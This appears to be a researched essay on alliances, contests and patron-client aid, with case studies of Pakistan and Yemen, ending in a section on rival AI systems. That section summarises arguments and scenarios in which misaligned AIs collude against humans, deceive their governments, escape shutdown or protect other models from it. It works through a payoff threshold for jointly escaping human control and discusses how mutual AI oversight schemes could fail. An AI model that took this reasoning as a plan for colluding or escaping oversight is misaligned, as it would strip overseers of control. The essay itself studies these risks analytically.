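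Suppose the prize is 450 and the players care only about money. If the allies will split the prize, each stands to gain 225, and together they should spend 50 against C's 100. Each ally leaves some of the work to the other because both benefit from any effort either makes. If they have to fight over the prize, each should spend 112.5 on that second contest, so beating C is worth only 112.5 to each. Their joint effort should then fall to 18, and C's to 72. C's chance of surviving rises from two thirds to four fifths because the allies expect to fight each other.

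A 2010 manuscript of this paper gives results from 240 students in Munich, each of whom played 12 rounds. They did not behave this way. In the later rounds, the allies together spent about 148 when they were going to split the prize and only slightly less when they were going to fight over it. Those who fought a former ally put in about as much effort as pairs of strangers competing for the same prize.

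In the published version, Ke and colleagues instead conclude that former allies fight each other "even more vigorously" than strangers do, and that expecting this fight weakens the allies' joint effort against the enemy. The Max Planck Society's public summary, *Once the conflict is over, solidarity in alliances goes out of the window*, adds that the allies together supplied only half as much effort as the single player, even when they were going to split the prize peacefully. The published results are closer to the theory, but the effects appeared in only one version of the study, so they probably depend on details of the design or the participants. In both versions, having fought on the same side did not make the winners gentler with each other.

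In a further experiment by Ke, Konrad and Morath (2015), the winning allies could choose between sharing and fighting. They were more likely to fight when the peaceful division was unequal, and the prospect of that fight again made the alliance less effective against the enemy. Some allies could also declare in advance that they would not attack each other. Because these declarations were not binding, they did not make a peaceful division more likely.

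## Governments paid to fight a lasting threat

The weaker allies in these models spare an enemy because they fear their partner. A weak government (the *client*) that receives money and weapons from a stronger partner (the *patron*) to fight an enemy has a different reason to spare it, since the payments may stop when the client wins. The patron is usually far away and has no wish to conquer the client. The client instead has to worry that the patron will lose interest.

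### A payment that stops on victory

Suppose a patron pays a government 100 a year for as long as an armed group operates on its territory. The government spends 50 of this on fighting the group, which does 30 worth of damage a year. The government is 20 a year better off than it would be at peace without the aid. If the damage rose above 50, the government would want to win. Until then, it has a reason to keep the group small but not to defeat it.

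Both sides would be better off if the patron paid the government 30 a year permanently in return for defeating the group. The patron would save 70 a year and the government would gain 10. But the patron would have no reason to keep paying once the group was gone, and the government knows this. This is the same commitment problem the weaker ally faces, with money at stake as well as safety.

The people harmed by the violence are often not the ones who receive the money. Ijaz (2022), a study of American military aid to Pakistan, notes that most of the country's political violence took place in the north-west, a region that Pakistan governed under a 1901 regulation until 2018 and that had historically lacked constitutional rights. Aid also depends on whether the group threatens the patron. *Fair Weather Allies* (Boutton and Carter, 2014) found that American aid follows terrorism against American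 interests and is generally unrelated to terrorism against anyone else, including formal allies. A client government therefore gains most from a group that attacks the patron's people but not the client's own capital.

### Do terrorist groups last longer where aid flows?

Economists call this problem *moral hazard*, meaning that people have less reason to prevent a loss if others protect them from it or pay them because of it. *Transnational terrorism, US military aid, and the incentive to misrepresent* (Bapat, 2011) models it. In each round, the United States sets the level of aid, and the host government then negotiates with the terrorists, defends itself or attacks them. Aid improves the government's chances in a fight, but winning would end the aid, so the terrorists survive. In the model, the United States still benefits, because the aid stops the government from making a deal that might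 have given the terrorists a share of power, but it doesn't get the victory it says it is paying for.

Bapat tested the model on terrorist groups between 1997 and 2006. Groups survived 59 per cent longer where the host government received American military aid, and 83 per cent longer where its foreign policy was also close to Washington's, presumably because the United States is more lenient with friendly governments.

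These figures are shaky. Bapat assigned each group the highest aid figure its host received during the group's life, and a group that lasts longer has more years in which its host might receive a large amount. Aid also tends to go where groups are hard to defeat. He tried to correct for this by predicting each host's aid from its population and type of government, but other researchers have found that both affect a group's survival directly. The aid he counted came from a programme for non-proliferation, counterterrorism and mine clearance, which is much smaller than the American budget for arming other countries.

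Kim, Li and Sandler (2021), in *Resident Terrorist Groups, Military Aid, and Moral Hazard*, repeated the test with yearly data on 487 groups from 1990 to 2013, and added aid from Britain, France and Germany. A 10 per cent rise in American aid lowered the odds that a group would collapse in a given year by about 1.5 per cent. Groups in countries with an average amount of American aid lasted 35 per cent longer than similar groups in countries with none. The figure was 30 per cent for British aid, 34 for French and 128 for German. The British, French and German effects were weaker when a host also had money from many other countries, perhaps because the host then had less to lose by defeating the group.

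The German figure looks suspicious, since few governments are likely to have spared terrorists mainly to keep German money coming. A different method of comparison halved that figure and more than tripled the French one. Only 69 of the groups collapsed in the whole period. To separate the effect of aid from its causes, Kim and colleagues used the donor's total government spending, which changes from year to year but is the same for every host. Anything else that made groups harder to defeat in years of high spending would therefore look like an effect of aid. The two studies make it fairly likely that aid prolongs some campaigns, but they provide little evidence of how much.

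Boutton's *Security Aid and the Counterterrorism Racket* (2015) summarizes two of his other studies. The first, published in 2014, compared aid with the duration and amount of terrorism in recipient countries. Aid helped to reduce terrorism where the recipient had no rival state, but was associated with more terrorism where it had at least one. Boutton argues that a government with a rival spends the aid on arming against that rival and plays up the terrorist threat to get more. The second study, later published as *Of terrorism and revenue* (2019), makes a similar argument about dictators who rule through payments to their followers and need a steady income to avoid a coup.

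His summary gives the direction of these effects but not their size, and rivalry alone may explain the pattern, since states with rivals often sponsor militants to use against them. Aid can also provoke attacks that the client does not want. The Cato Institute's *Paying Them to Hate Us* reports that doubling American military aid to a country raised the risk of anti-American terrorism from there by 4.4 percentage points. That result would fit either a client that protects terrorists or a population that resents the patron.

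### What a patron can get for its money

Berman and Lake's *Proxy Wars* (2019) is a collection of case studies, from Denmark under German occupation to Colombia's drug war, about strong states that get local leaders to do burdensome work for them. Clara Suong's chapter on Pakistan is subtitled "Washington's Small Stick." The book argues that clients generally respond to rewards and punishments if the patron actually uses them and the two sides' aims are not too far apart. If they are, the patron has to do the job itself or give up.

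Powell (2019), in *Why Some Persistent Problems Persist*, is less hopeful. In his model, the patron can see exactly how hard the client is trying, but still gets very little when solving the patron's problem would do the client lasting harm, such as making it a new enemy, and take away its leverage over the patron.

Each year the patron pays the client, which keeps the money whatever it does and then chooses how hard to try. Effort is the chance of solving the problem that year. If the client shirks, the payments end. When the patron would rather live with the problem than tackle it directly, the greatest effort it can buy is

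*e* = β(1 − β)*x* / (β(1 − β)*x* + *a*)

where *x* is the yearly payment, *a* is the yearly cost to the client once it has solved the problem, and β is what next year's money is worth as a share of this year's. Suppose the patron can pay at most 100 and *a* is 20. With β at 0.9, effort is 9/29, or 31 per cent, and the problem lasts a little over three years on average. With β at 0.99, effort falls below 5 per cent and the problem lasts about 21 years.

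Patience usually helps people cooperate, because they care about the future rewards of keeping a bargain. Here it makes cooperation harder, because a patient client cares more about permanently losing its payments after victory. This problem would disappear if the patron could promise to keep paying afterwards.

### Pakistan after 2001

Pakistan had already helped win one American war and lost its aid afterwards. According to Powell, American aid was down to $141 million in 1979, the year the United States concluded that Pakistan was secretly trying to build a nuclear weapon. Soviet troops entered Afghanistan that December. The United States set aside its nuclear objections and paid Pakistan to pass weapons to the Afghan resistance, and aid peaked at almost $1.3 billion in 1988. The Soviets left in early 1989. In October 1990 the United States suspended aid because of the nuclear programme,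 and by 1992 aid had fallen below $35 million.

After the attacks of September 2001 the United States needed Pakistan again, and American aid averaged more than $2.3 billion a year for the rest of the decade. Meanwhile, the leaders of the Afghan Taliban, whom American troops were fighting across the border, lived in Pakistan. The Haqqani network, a group allied with the Taliban, was also based there. In 2011 Admiral Mike Mullen, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called the network "a veritable arm" of Pakistan's intelligence service.

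The aid figures and the safe havens are well documented, but the claim that Pakistan sheltered the Taliban to keep the aid is a rather weak allegation. Ryan Crocker, a former American ambassador to both countries, said the Pakistanis meant to take whatever the Americans offered for as long as it lasted. But his main point was that they expected the Americans to leave, and would not make an enemy of the Taliban that they would then have to face alone. Boutton thinks they feared facing India without American support, and that the Haqqanis were insurance against an American departure. On either account, Pakistan had a reason to shelter the Taliban that did not depend on the money.

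Writing in a journal of CSIS, a Washington research institute, Paul Miller argued in 2012 that parts of the Pakistani state were willingly helping the militants, and that the many people in Washington who had at first blamed weakness were wrong. The army's record supports this view. In 2009 it fought large and costly campaigns in Swat and South Waziristan against militants who were attacking Pakistan, while the Haqqanis, who were not, stayed safe in North Waziristan. This pattern suggests that the army was neither too weak to fight nor trying to make every threat last.

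The government's weakness still explains part of the pattern. In an earlier version of the same study, Ijaz found that violence fell most in districts close to a military headquarters, so American money may have bought more security in places the army could already reach.

### Yemen under Saleh

Yemen looks more like the numerical example, but the evidence is thinner. After al-Qaeda bombed the American destroyer *Cole* in the port of Aden in 2000, the United States sharply increased its aid to President Ali Abdullah Saleh, which paid for a new paramilitary force. It reduced the aid in 2005. In February 2006, 23 prisoners tunnelled out of a jail in the capital, Sanaa. Two of them later led al-Qaeda in the Arabian Peninsula, which tried to blow up aircraft bound for the United States in 2009 and 2010. A Yemeni official said of those plots, "In retrospect, the planned attacks were a blessing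 for us."

Boutton believes Saleh learned from the 2005 aid cut that without al-Qaeda, Yemen was just another poor country. He interprets the escapes, and Saleh's amnesties for al-Qaeda leaders, partly as ways of getting security aid to use against enemies at home. The aid cut and the escape are facts, but the claim that Saleh allowed the escape is inferred from who benefited, the kind of reasoning the Roman senators used against Rhodes. The official's remark shows that somebody in the government saw the advantage of the attacks afterwards, but not that the government planned them.

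Saleh's government was also weak. It had little control over the tribal countryside, and from 2004 it was fighting a Houthi rebellion in the north. After he lost power in 2012, al-Qaeda's territory grew. In May 2015 Boutton wrote that the group controlled nearly the whole southern half of the country, which was probably an exaggeration. But if Saleh's cunning had been the main thing keeping al-Qaeda alive, the group should have done worse without him.

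A patron can seldom tell whether a client government is weak or dishonest. Bapat, De la Calle and Hinkkainen (2016), in *Economic Sanctions, Transnational Terrorism, and the Incentive to Misrepresent*, start from the policy of punishing governments that sponsor terrorists and helping those that only have terrorists on their soil. This policy gives a sponsor an incentive to pretend that it is unable to remove the terrorists.

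### What patrons do about it

Boutton recommends basing aid on the effort a country has already shown, not on how much terrorism it suffers. The United States tried something like this in 2009, when the Kerry–Lugar Act made some security aid to Pakistan depend on the secretary of state certifying that the country was acting against militants. Hillary Clinton gave that certification in March 2011. Less than two months later, American commandos killed Osama bin Laden in a house near Pakistan's military academy.

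Better monitoring would have caught some waste, since American officials in Islamabad worried in 2008 that as much as 70 per cent of the aid had been misspent. In Powell's model, however, monitoring doesn't solve the main problem. Brekhov's article on aid as insurance, *Foreign Aid and Policy Concessions* (2026), treats some diversion as part of an efficient bargain between countries with conflicting interests, and applies this to Pakistan and Yemen. If the patron uses aid partly to steady the client's income, aid can be high when cooperation is low even if nobody has cheated.

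A patron can also pay for quiet instead of victory. Powell models this for nuclear agreements, in which a country suspends its programme but could restart it. Suppose an active programme would cost the patron 100 a year, the patron pays 60 a year to keep it suspended, and β is 0.9. The patron will keep paying only if the client could restart within about four years. If a restart took longer, the patron would do better to stop paying and benefit from the quiet until the programme resumed. Applied to terrorism, the model implies that a patron buying quiet on these terms has to accept that the client will keep the group in reserve.

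A patron can also put pressure on its client through direct action. Suppose, in the earlier example, that the patron would rather solve the problem itself than live with it, and that its intervention would cost the client 10 a year. The greatest effort the patron can get from the client then rises from 31 to 47 per cent. The United States carried out drone strikes in Pakistan and Yemen and the raid on bin Laden, but it never wanted to take over the whole fight in either country.

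A patron finds it hardest to threaten to leave when it most needs help. While the United States had large forces in Afghanistan, many of their supplies came through Pakistan. Pakistan closed the roads for seven months after American aircraft killed 24 of its soldiers in November 2011. The United States suspended security aid to Pakistan in January 2018, when it had far fewer troops to supply.

A patron that realizes its client is acting in bad faith doesn't always leave, because even a little help may be worth the money. In the example with β at 0.9 and no direct action, the patron should keep paying 100 a year as long as the problem costs it more than about 32. Below that, it can do without the client, and evidence of bad faith makes the client easier to drop. The client is therefore safest if it is useful enough to keep but never fully succeeds, which is hard to manage if the threat has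 aims of its own.

Dropping a client can also do harm. *Aid shocks and political conflict* (Graham 2026) found that the sudden disruption of American foreign assistance in 2025 substantially increased conflict, including riots and battles between armed groups. This was aid of all kinds, so the result is better evidence about poor places losing income than about clients who had been sparing an enemy. Formal commitments may help a little. *Foreign aid and transnational terrorism* (Pascoe 2026) found that countries that ratified United Nations counterterrorism conventions received more aid, and that the aid worked better against terrorism.

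Pakistan was right that the Americans would leave Afghanistan. They left in August 2021, and the Taliban retook the country after twenty years. Attacks inside Pakistan by the Pakistani Taliban, a separate but allied movement, then increased. Pakistan accused the Afghan Taliban, its old ally, of sheltering the group, and in October 2025 the two countries' forces fought along the border.

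## Rival AI systems and the fear of a deal without humans

Pakistan was in demand as long as stronger powers were fighting over Afghanistan. Some writers hope that humans could hold a similar position among AI systems more capable than they are. If several such systems had different goals, each would have a reason to stop the others from taking over and might value human help in doing so.

### Rivals that watch each other

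The science-fiction writer David Brin (2026) wants AI systems to hold each other accountable the way human rivals do. Lawyers, businesses and scientists expose one another's faults because they gain by it. Brin calls this "reciprocal competition" and thinks it is the only method that has ever tamed human predators. He has less faith in teaching AI systems ethics, because their training data is full of counterexamples.

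The novelist Neal Stephenson based his version on nature in *Remarks on AI from NZ* (2025). Humans have always lived among other intelligences, such as sheepdogs, ravens and dragonflies, and competition keeps any one species from dominating completely. Even a Tyrannosaurus had to worry about the horns of a Triceratops. He suggested training AIs to fight other AIs, and said that if he had the time and knowledge he would build some solely to prey on existing models by feeding them false data, cutting off their power and scaring away their investors.

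He was giving a ten-minute talk meant to provoke discussion, and said he wasn't qualified to do more. Nature is a doubtful model, because competition has driven many species extinct while keeping the whole system diverse. In the discussion afterwards he compared humans to the mites that live on people's eyelashes. The mites eat dead skin, do no harm and don't know that humans exist, and he thought people might similarly thrive on what far more powerful AIs throw away. But the mites are safe because nobody bothers to remove them, whereas a weaker ally is safe because somebody needs it.

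The most developed version is in the Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players*, a chapter of the book *Gaming the Future*. It argues that civilisation already restrains powerful organisations without getting everyone to agree on goals. The United States Constitution, for example, sets institutions against each other and gives each limited powers, with the modest aim of avoiding tyranny. The chapter proposes bringing AIs into a similar system as many small players, each with an interest in upholding the rules that let it trade with the others. It also quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI, who expects a great many AIs to work together to stop the occasional bad one.

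Foresight has another reason to avoid a single dominant AI. If a government believed, even wrongly, that a rival's AI was about to take over the world, it would have a motive to attack first, possibly with nuclear weapons.

The blog Bayesian Investor replied in 2022 that the Constitution works partly because politicians have a limited ability to collude, and that AIs will probably cooperate better with each other than with humans. It also questioned whether voluntary cooperation would protect anyone who can't take part in the negotiations. Cats, for example, have done well at getting humans to feed them and pay their medical bills, but humans still cooperate to spay them.

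In the example of three powers, humans are Three, and the AIs are Four and Five. Three is safe as long as it can tip the balance and Four and Five cannot trust each other. The first condition depends on how long AIs need anything from humans. The main objection to the proposal concerns the second condition.

### Whose rivalry it is

The companies and governments that build AI systems compete with each other, but their AIs may not be rivals. An AI that wants what its developer wants would have the same rivals as its developer. But an AI with goals of its own has no obvious reason to care whether its developer wins, and the proposal is meant to protect humans from that kind of AI.

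AI 2027, a 2025 scenario by a group of forecasters, illustrates the difference. In the ending where the United States keeps racing China, an American company's AI secretly works against its makers. Early in 2028 the leading Chinese AI recognises this, because it would do the same if it had the chance. The two have somewhat different goals but agree to support each other against the humans. The American AI then tells its government that China is building terrifying weapons, and the Chinese AI makes the same argument in Beijing. Both governments respond by giving the AIs more control over weapons and factories, so the continued hostility between the states helps the AIs.

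In a sequel, the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), the United States shuts down an AI called Agent-4 after tests suggest that its goals conflict with those of humans. Copies escape, and Agent-4 offers its services to dozens of governments, telling them that America wants to dominate the world. More than a dozen accept, including Russia, Iran, Brazil, India and Pakistan, so governments that look like independent powers all rely on advice from the same AI.

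Rivalry between AIs can also end because their owners reach an agreement. In the same story, two American companies merge and keep only one of their two leading models. These events are fictional and prove nothing about what AIs will do, but they show that a world of competing companies and states may contain far fewer independent counterweights than it appears to, and that competition for customers or military power is little evidence of whether the AIs would refuse a deal with each other.

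### Reading each other's code

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone, made the objection in his 2022 list *AGI Ruin*. He wrote that the natural outcome of a world with twenty superintelligences, meaning AIs far more capable than any human, is that they "cooperate with each other but not with humanity."

Yudkowsky rejects a scheme in which one AI checks another AI's designs for hidden dangers. The scheme assumes that the checker has no reason to protect the designer because the two have different goals. He argues that the designer could commit itself to sharing the gains with any checker that approves its work. If the checker can read the designer's code and confirm that the commitment is real, it does better by approving the work than by reporting the danger. Humans can't make a matching offer because they can't follow the code well enough to verify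 a promise or to give one that an AI could verify.

Thane Ruthenis, in *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* (2023), describes a version of the deal that needs no inspection. Ruthenis expects very capable reasoners to become more alike, because there is only one reality to reason about correctly. Each could then predict the others by examining its own reasoning, and would conclude that they would make the same choice it did about whether to keep an unspoken bargain or cheat.

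This argument depends on how alike the AIs are. Suppose two AIs would gain 50 each by jointly escaping human control, and 10 each if they both reported each other. If only one reports the other, it gets 80 and the other gets nothing. An AI that thinks its choice is unrelated to the other's should report, since it gets 80 instead of 50 if the other cooperates, and 10 instead of nothing if the other reports it. But if it thinks the other will make the same choice with probability *p*, cooperating is worth 50*p* and reporting is worth 10*p* + 80(1 − *p*), so cooperating is better when *p* is above two thirds.

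Copies of a single model could easily pass that threshold. It is much less clear that systems from different companies would, and the proposal relies on rival systems. A government that wanted AIs to police each other would therefore be unwise to use two copies of the same model.

Reading an AI's code is also harder than it sounds, because today's systems consist largely of enormous arrays of numbers that even their developers only partly understand. An AI isn't guaranteed to understand its own numbers either. Bayesian Investor adds that an AI might lie about what code it is running. The blogger doubts that AIs of roughly human ability will be good at this kind of cooperation, since evolution selected people heavily for understanding each other, while developers have other priorities for AIs. He expects some delay before AIs can make such deals, but doesn't know what humans would do with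 the time.

Ruthenis points out that humans who could verify an AI's values by reading its code would simply build one that shared their own, and would no longer need to join the AIs' bargain or play rivals against each other. If that is right, distrust between AIs protects humans only until someone learns to verify an AI's goals. If AIs learn first and keep the method secret, they can make binding promises to each other that leave humans out.

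### A successor with both parents' goals

AIs that could verify each other's goals might go further and design a new AI to replace them. Its goals would combine theirs, for instance 60 per cent one and 40 per cent the other, and they would hand everything over to it. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, lists this as one possibility. Another is that AIs fuse their minds directly to avoid wasting resources on competition. In either case, humans would have no rivalry left to exploit.

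In AI 2027, neither side would need to trust the other because both replace their old AIs gradually and monitor each other as they do. A side that cheated when the replacement was 30 per cent complete would have to fight all of its adversary's machinery while 30 per cent of its own was already running the new AI, which is bound to the treaty. Once most of the machines had changed over, the new AI would also hunt down any secret data centres that either side had kept.

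In the story, the United States and China sign an arms treaty along these lines in 2029. Both governments inspect and celebrate the agreement, and their leaders believe that the new AI, Consensus-1, will want both countries to flourish. Instead, it carries out a compromise between the two old AIs and kills nearly everyone in 2030. Similarly, Poland's parliament approved an agreement that harmed its own country when it ratified the partition of 1772 under pressure from the three powers that had carried it out.

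The AIs would still have to agree on shares, and the commitment problem applies to them too. An AI that expects to fall behind has reason to act first, perhaps by warning humans. In AI 2027, the American AI is far more capable than the Chinese one, so it's unclear why it settles for a real compromise when it could wait. It may want to avoid a damaging fight.

The AI Futures Project's sequel covers this in more detail. Agent-4 and its Chinese partner expect to lose to America eventually, and put their chance of taking over the world at only 10 per cent. They offer to leave Earth alone in return for most of space. Making enough special chips to enforce the deal takes nearly a year. Meanwhile, the world shuts down about 90 per cent of its AI computing power, human inspectors watch the rest, and the deal could break down at any moment.

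That year is a weak point in the argument that AIs would settle without humans. Even in this story, the AIs need human factories, inspectors and signatures to make their promises binding. Humans would have considerable leverage then, if they understood what they were signing. The leaders in the story don't, because most of them take advice from the AIs that are making the deal.

### A year of talks between two meetings

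Ruthenis considers code-reading and similar ideas plausible but unnecessary. Oligarchs who fear and hate each other still exploit the same population, and rival empires have cooperated to enslave the same peoples. Ruthenis argues that this happens because the strong talk to each other more often and more easily than they talk to the weak.

In the essay's example, two industrial nations that are old enemies reach the territory of a pre-industrial tribe. A clever member of the tribe offers each nation local knowledge and help in trapping the other, in return for protection. One nation finds the offer attractive and takes it home to consider. Before its diplomats next meet the tribe, they meet their enemies several times. To win a minor argument, they hint that the tribe dislikes the other side, which makes the other side more suspicious and the planned trap less likely to work. Soon both nations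 know what the tribe is doing. The enemy makes a counter-offer, perhaps a concession on an unrelated treaty, that is worth more than anything the tribe has. The two nations then divide the territory between them.

This mechanism works even if the strong parties don't trust each other or make a lasting peace, because the enemy only has to outbid the tribe once. Five did much the same in the models of essential states when it paid Four to drop Three's plan. European governments talked to each other constantly before 1914 and still went to war, so frequent contact does not end rivalry, but it does make it hard for an outsider to profit from that rivalry unnoticed.

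AIs could think much faster than humans. In the scenario AI 2027, the researchers are 300,000 copies of one AI, each thinking at roughly fifty times human speed, so they do about a year of work in a week. If two such groups were rivals, they could hold a year of negotiations between weekly meetings with humans.

Humans might try to offset this by rewarding any AI that reports a plot. *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, from If Anyone Builds It, compares the result to a few children ruling a city of warring sociopaths and paying informers from a chest of treasure, which works until the sociopaths can take the chest.

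The same answer argues that such a scheme is most likely to fail just as the work nears completion. The usual plan is to have untrustworthy AIs help humans build a superintelligence that is safely on the human side. Those AIs will never again have a chance at power if the plan succeeds, so *If Anyone Builds It* expects them to search hardest for a way to collude near the end.

This puts the AIs in the weaker ally's position, with the same reason Polybius attributed to Hiero for keeping their partner from winning completely. Offering them something they could keep after the work was done might reduce the danger, but they would need grounds to believe the offer.

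### Small peoples between empires

The tribe in Ruthenis's essay is invented, but real empires have often made agreements about other peoples without including them. The treaty of Utrecht in 1713 described the Iroquois, a league of five nations in what is now New York, as British subjects without their agreement. In 1783 Britain gave up the land south of the Great Lakes to the United States in a treaty that did not mention the native nations that had fought on the British side. Fourteen powers met in Berlin in 1884 to set rules for claiming African territory, with no African delegates present.

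The Iroquois nevertheless profited from the rivalry between Britain and France for about half a century. In 1701 they made peace with the French and their native allies at Montreal and renewed their friendship with the English at Albany. Both empires gave them presents and courted their warriors, whose support could have decided a frontier war. The Iroquois position weakened in 1760, when the French surrendered Canada. The British commander, Jeffery Amherst, cut the presents and restricted the supply of gunpowder. In 1763 nations around the Great Lakes and some of the Senecas, the westernmost Iroquois, rose against the British and captured several forts. London then hurried out a ban on settlement west of the Appalachians, so the native nations still had some leverage after the French defeat.

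Siam, now Thailand, lay between British Burma and French Indochina. France sent gunboats to Bangkok in 1893 and took the land east of the Mekong. Three years later, Britain and France agreed to keep their armies out of central Siam because each wanted a buffer between their colonies. The deal protected Siam, though Siam had no part in making it. Siam lost more land on its borders over the next fifteen years but never became a colony. Two AIs might also want a neutral party between them, though it's hard to say why that party would have to be human.

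Ethiopia did best of the three. Emperor Menelik II bought rifles and artillery from European states that were competing for influence at his court, and in 1896 he used such weapons to destroy an Italian army at Adwa. Ethiopia could therefore fight back when Britain, France and Italy agreed on their respective interests there ten years later.

Unlike Ruthenis's tribe, these peoples could hurt an empire that ignored them, and they knew the empires well. The Iroquois had dealt with both sides for generations, and the king of Siam employed European advisers. Humans would probably need AI advisers to follow negotiations between AIs, and would then have to ask whose side the advisers were on. Menelik's example is more encouraging. Humans may gain most from a rivalry between AIs by obtaining things they can check and keep, such as fixes for insecure software, while the AIs are still competing to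 supply them.

### Would any AI side with humans?

A reader who replied to Ruthenis's essay thought that it attacked the wrong version of the proposal. In the reader's view, AIs that at least partly share human values have a common cause, which entirely selfish AIs lack, and could form a coalition around humanity. The selfish AIs might then form a counter-coalition, as the Axis powers did in the Second World War, but only out of necessity.

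The AI Futures Project's sequel explores this possibility. An AI called Elara-3 really is on the human side. Its advantages are that its claims about itself are true and that human support eventually gives it more computing power than its enemies. Its enemies can threaten mass killing and act without anyone's permission. Elara-3 and the United States would probably win an all-out conflict, but because they care about the people who would die, they settle for a quarter of space and the two hostile AIs take the rest. Even this ending assumes that a company built a trustworthy AI, and the lead author says he is more optimistic about that than his colleagues are. In his story, the rivalry mattered mainly because more companies meant more chances that one would succeed.

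The blog Bayesian Investor considers a related hope, that many AIs might each have slightly wrong versions of human values and their errors would cancel out when they negotiated. The blog calls it "wildly optimistic" to expect the errors to be mostly uncorrelated. Companies that use similar data and methods are likely to make similar mistakes.

The second reply concerns reputation. In *Eigenism*, Hendrycks (2026) argues that AIs will have to rely on each other to run shared infrastructure and carry out complicated tasks. An AI that abandons a weak partner shows the others that it keeps its commitments only while the balance of power favours doing so. Every AI will also become obsolete one day, so a rule that allows the strong to discard obsolete partners would eventually apply to the AI that first took advantage of it.

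Hendrycks concedes that reputation is rarely an absolute deterrent, and history suggests that it can be a weak one. Rome's treatment of Rhodes and Pergamon did not make the remaining kings avoid Rome, because they had nowhere else to go. A bad reputation hurts a strong power only if others can refuse to deal with it. European governments also broke many treaties with native peoples and still signed treaties with each other, because each assumed that the other side distinguished between an empire and a tribe. AIs might similarly distinguish between other AIs and humans, especially if they had all taken part in betraying humans.

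The argument about becoming obsolete is better because it doesn't depend on what AIs think of humans. A leading AI that expects stronger successors has a selfish reason to want a custom of protecting the weak. But the custom is worth following only if the successors follow it too, and an AI that can design its own successor, as in AI 2027, can protect itself more directly.

Hendrycks also proposes relationships closer to friendship. He argues that if particular AIs shared long private histories with particular people, those people would become part of what the AIs were trying to preserve. An attack on humanity would then be an attack on many AIs, and would unite otherwise separate factions to defend humanity. This depends on developers building AIs that value such ties, so rivalry between AI systems would not provide this protection by itself.

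The engineer Eric Drexler has a more limited plan, summarised on the blog Bayesian Investor. Developers would use several different systems to propose answers and others to criticise them, so that a single honest critic could spoil a conspiracy. Each system would work on one problem at a time, keep no memory of earlier ones, and know only what the task required. The systems would therefore have no continuing relationship in which to make a bargain. Bayesian Investor gives the plan a 50 per cent chance of providing enough time to find something more stable. He doesn't consider the drawbacks prohibitive, but doubts that ordinary developers would accept them unless many people were already worried about collusion.

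### What AI agents have done so far

Experiments with current AI agents give some evidence about whether they fight or cooperate, but little about whether they would cooperate at a third party's expense. In these experiments, language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, play strategy games under rules set by an experimenter.

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) had four models play 320 games of war and peace, 80 under each of four conditions. In the basic game, 65 per cent ended in war. Adding players raised this to 81.3 per cent, and letting the players communicate lowered it to 42.5 per cent. When the players knew the game would last exactly ten rounds, every game ended in war. GPT-5 went to war in 96.3 per cent of its games across all four conditions.

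The effect of communication supports Ruthenis's point that talking helps rivals settle, though more than two fifths of the games still ended in war. The effect of extra players is evidence against the hope that more AIs will mean a calmer balance. The result for games with a known ending bears on the warning in *If Anyone Builds It* about AIs that can see their usefulness running out. With 80 games in each group, gaps this large are unlikely to be due to chance. But the models differed widely, so none of the figures represents AI in general.

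In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), language models shared a network or chose how much of a product to sell. They were told to maximise their own gains over several rounds, and that one player's gain need not be another's loss. They tended to maximise their combined gains instead of competing, though the results depend on the model and the wording of the instructions, according to the paper.

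In the selling game, which economists call a Cournot game, the customers are a weaker party with no part in choosing the quantities. Suppose the price of a product is 12 minus the total quantity, and two sellers have no costs. If they compete, each sells 4 units at a price of 4 and earns 16. If they cooperate, each sells 3 units at a price of 6 and earns 18. The sellers gain 2 each, while the customers' benefit, the difference between what they would have been willing to pay and what they do pay, falls from 32 to 18. Cooperation like this between two AIs looks good, but from the customers' point of view it is a cartel. Neither seller has to break a rule or dislike the customers for this to happen.

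Evidence that AI systems balance against a leader is mostly anecdotal. In 2025 the media company Every had language models play Diplomacy, a board game about alliances before the First World War. In one game Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was close to winning when OpenAI's o3 organised a coalition against it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, until then Gemini's ally, joined after o3 promised a four-way draw, which the rules of the contest did not allow. Then o3 turned on Claude and won. The coalition stopped the leader, as the balance of power predicts, but Claude was no safer afterwards. One game proves little, but current models can evidently organise against a leader and then betray an ally who helped.

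Research on alliances among AI agents has only begun. *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) notes that related studies mostly concern two players or groups with fixed membership, so they cannot show whether agents would form an alliance that excluded somebody. There is also little evidence that AIs would report each other. Hendrycks cites a 2026 study by Potter and colleagues which found that AI models act to protect other models from being shut down, and mutual policing would require them to do the opposite.

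## How long humans would be needed, and what the rivalry would cost

Even if rival AI systems never manage to make a deal behind humanity's back, humans would be safe only while at least one of the rivals needed them. The coalition model that Acemoglu and colleagues built for juntas gives a rough idea of how long that might last. They did not write about AI, so this reference applies their model to a case they did not consider.

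### One against ten and a half

If humanity has a strength of 1 and two blocs of AI systems have strengths of 10 and 10.5, humans are weak but pivotal, because they and the weaker bloc together have 11, enough to outweigh the stronger bloc. They are also fairly safe. If the blocs joined forces to remove them, the stronger bloc could then remove the weaker one, so the weaker bloc should refuse. Its share of the prize would also rise only from 46.5 to 48.8 per cent.

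If both blocs grow tenfold, to 100 and 105, while humans stay at 1, the stronger bloc still leads the weaker one by 5 per cent, but humans and the weaker bloc together have only 101. The stronger bloc wins alone and has no military reason to keep either of them.

In this model, humans matter only while the gap between the blocs is smaller than human strength. If the stronger bloc leads by 5 per cent, humans stop mattering once the weaker bloc is 20 times as strong as humanity. With a 20 per cent lead, this happens at 5 times. If AI strength doubles every four months and one bloc is always a month behind, the leader is always about 19 per cent stronger, so humans stop mattering once the weaker bloc is a little over five times as strong as humanity.

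The change is more gradual if the stronger side can lose. In Polborn and Polborn's formula, with α at 4, human help raises the weaker bloc's chance of winning from 45 to 55 per cent when the blocs' strengths are 10 and 10.5. When they are 100 and 105, it raises that chance from 45 to 46 per cent. The weaker bloc might still accept the help but would have little reason to offer much in return.

Human strength need not stay at 1. People may have AI tools they can trust, and for some years humans will run the power stations and chip factories that AI systems depend on. An AI that could easily win a war against humans might still be unable to keep its own computers running without human workers.

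### What an AI would pay for

In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) asks how long that kind of dependence could protect people. He tests whether humans end up at least as well off as they were before AI. A peaceful deal that both sides accept can fail this test, because bargaining guarantees each side only what it would get if talks broke down.

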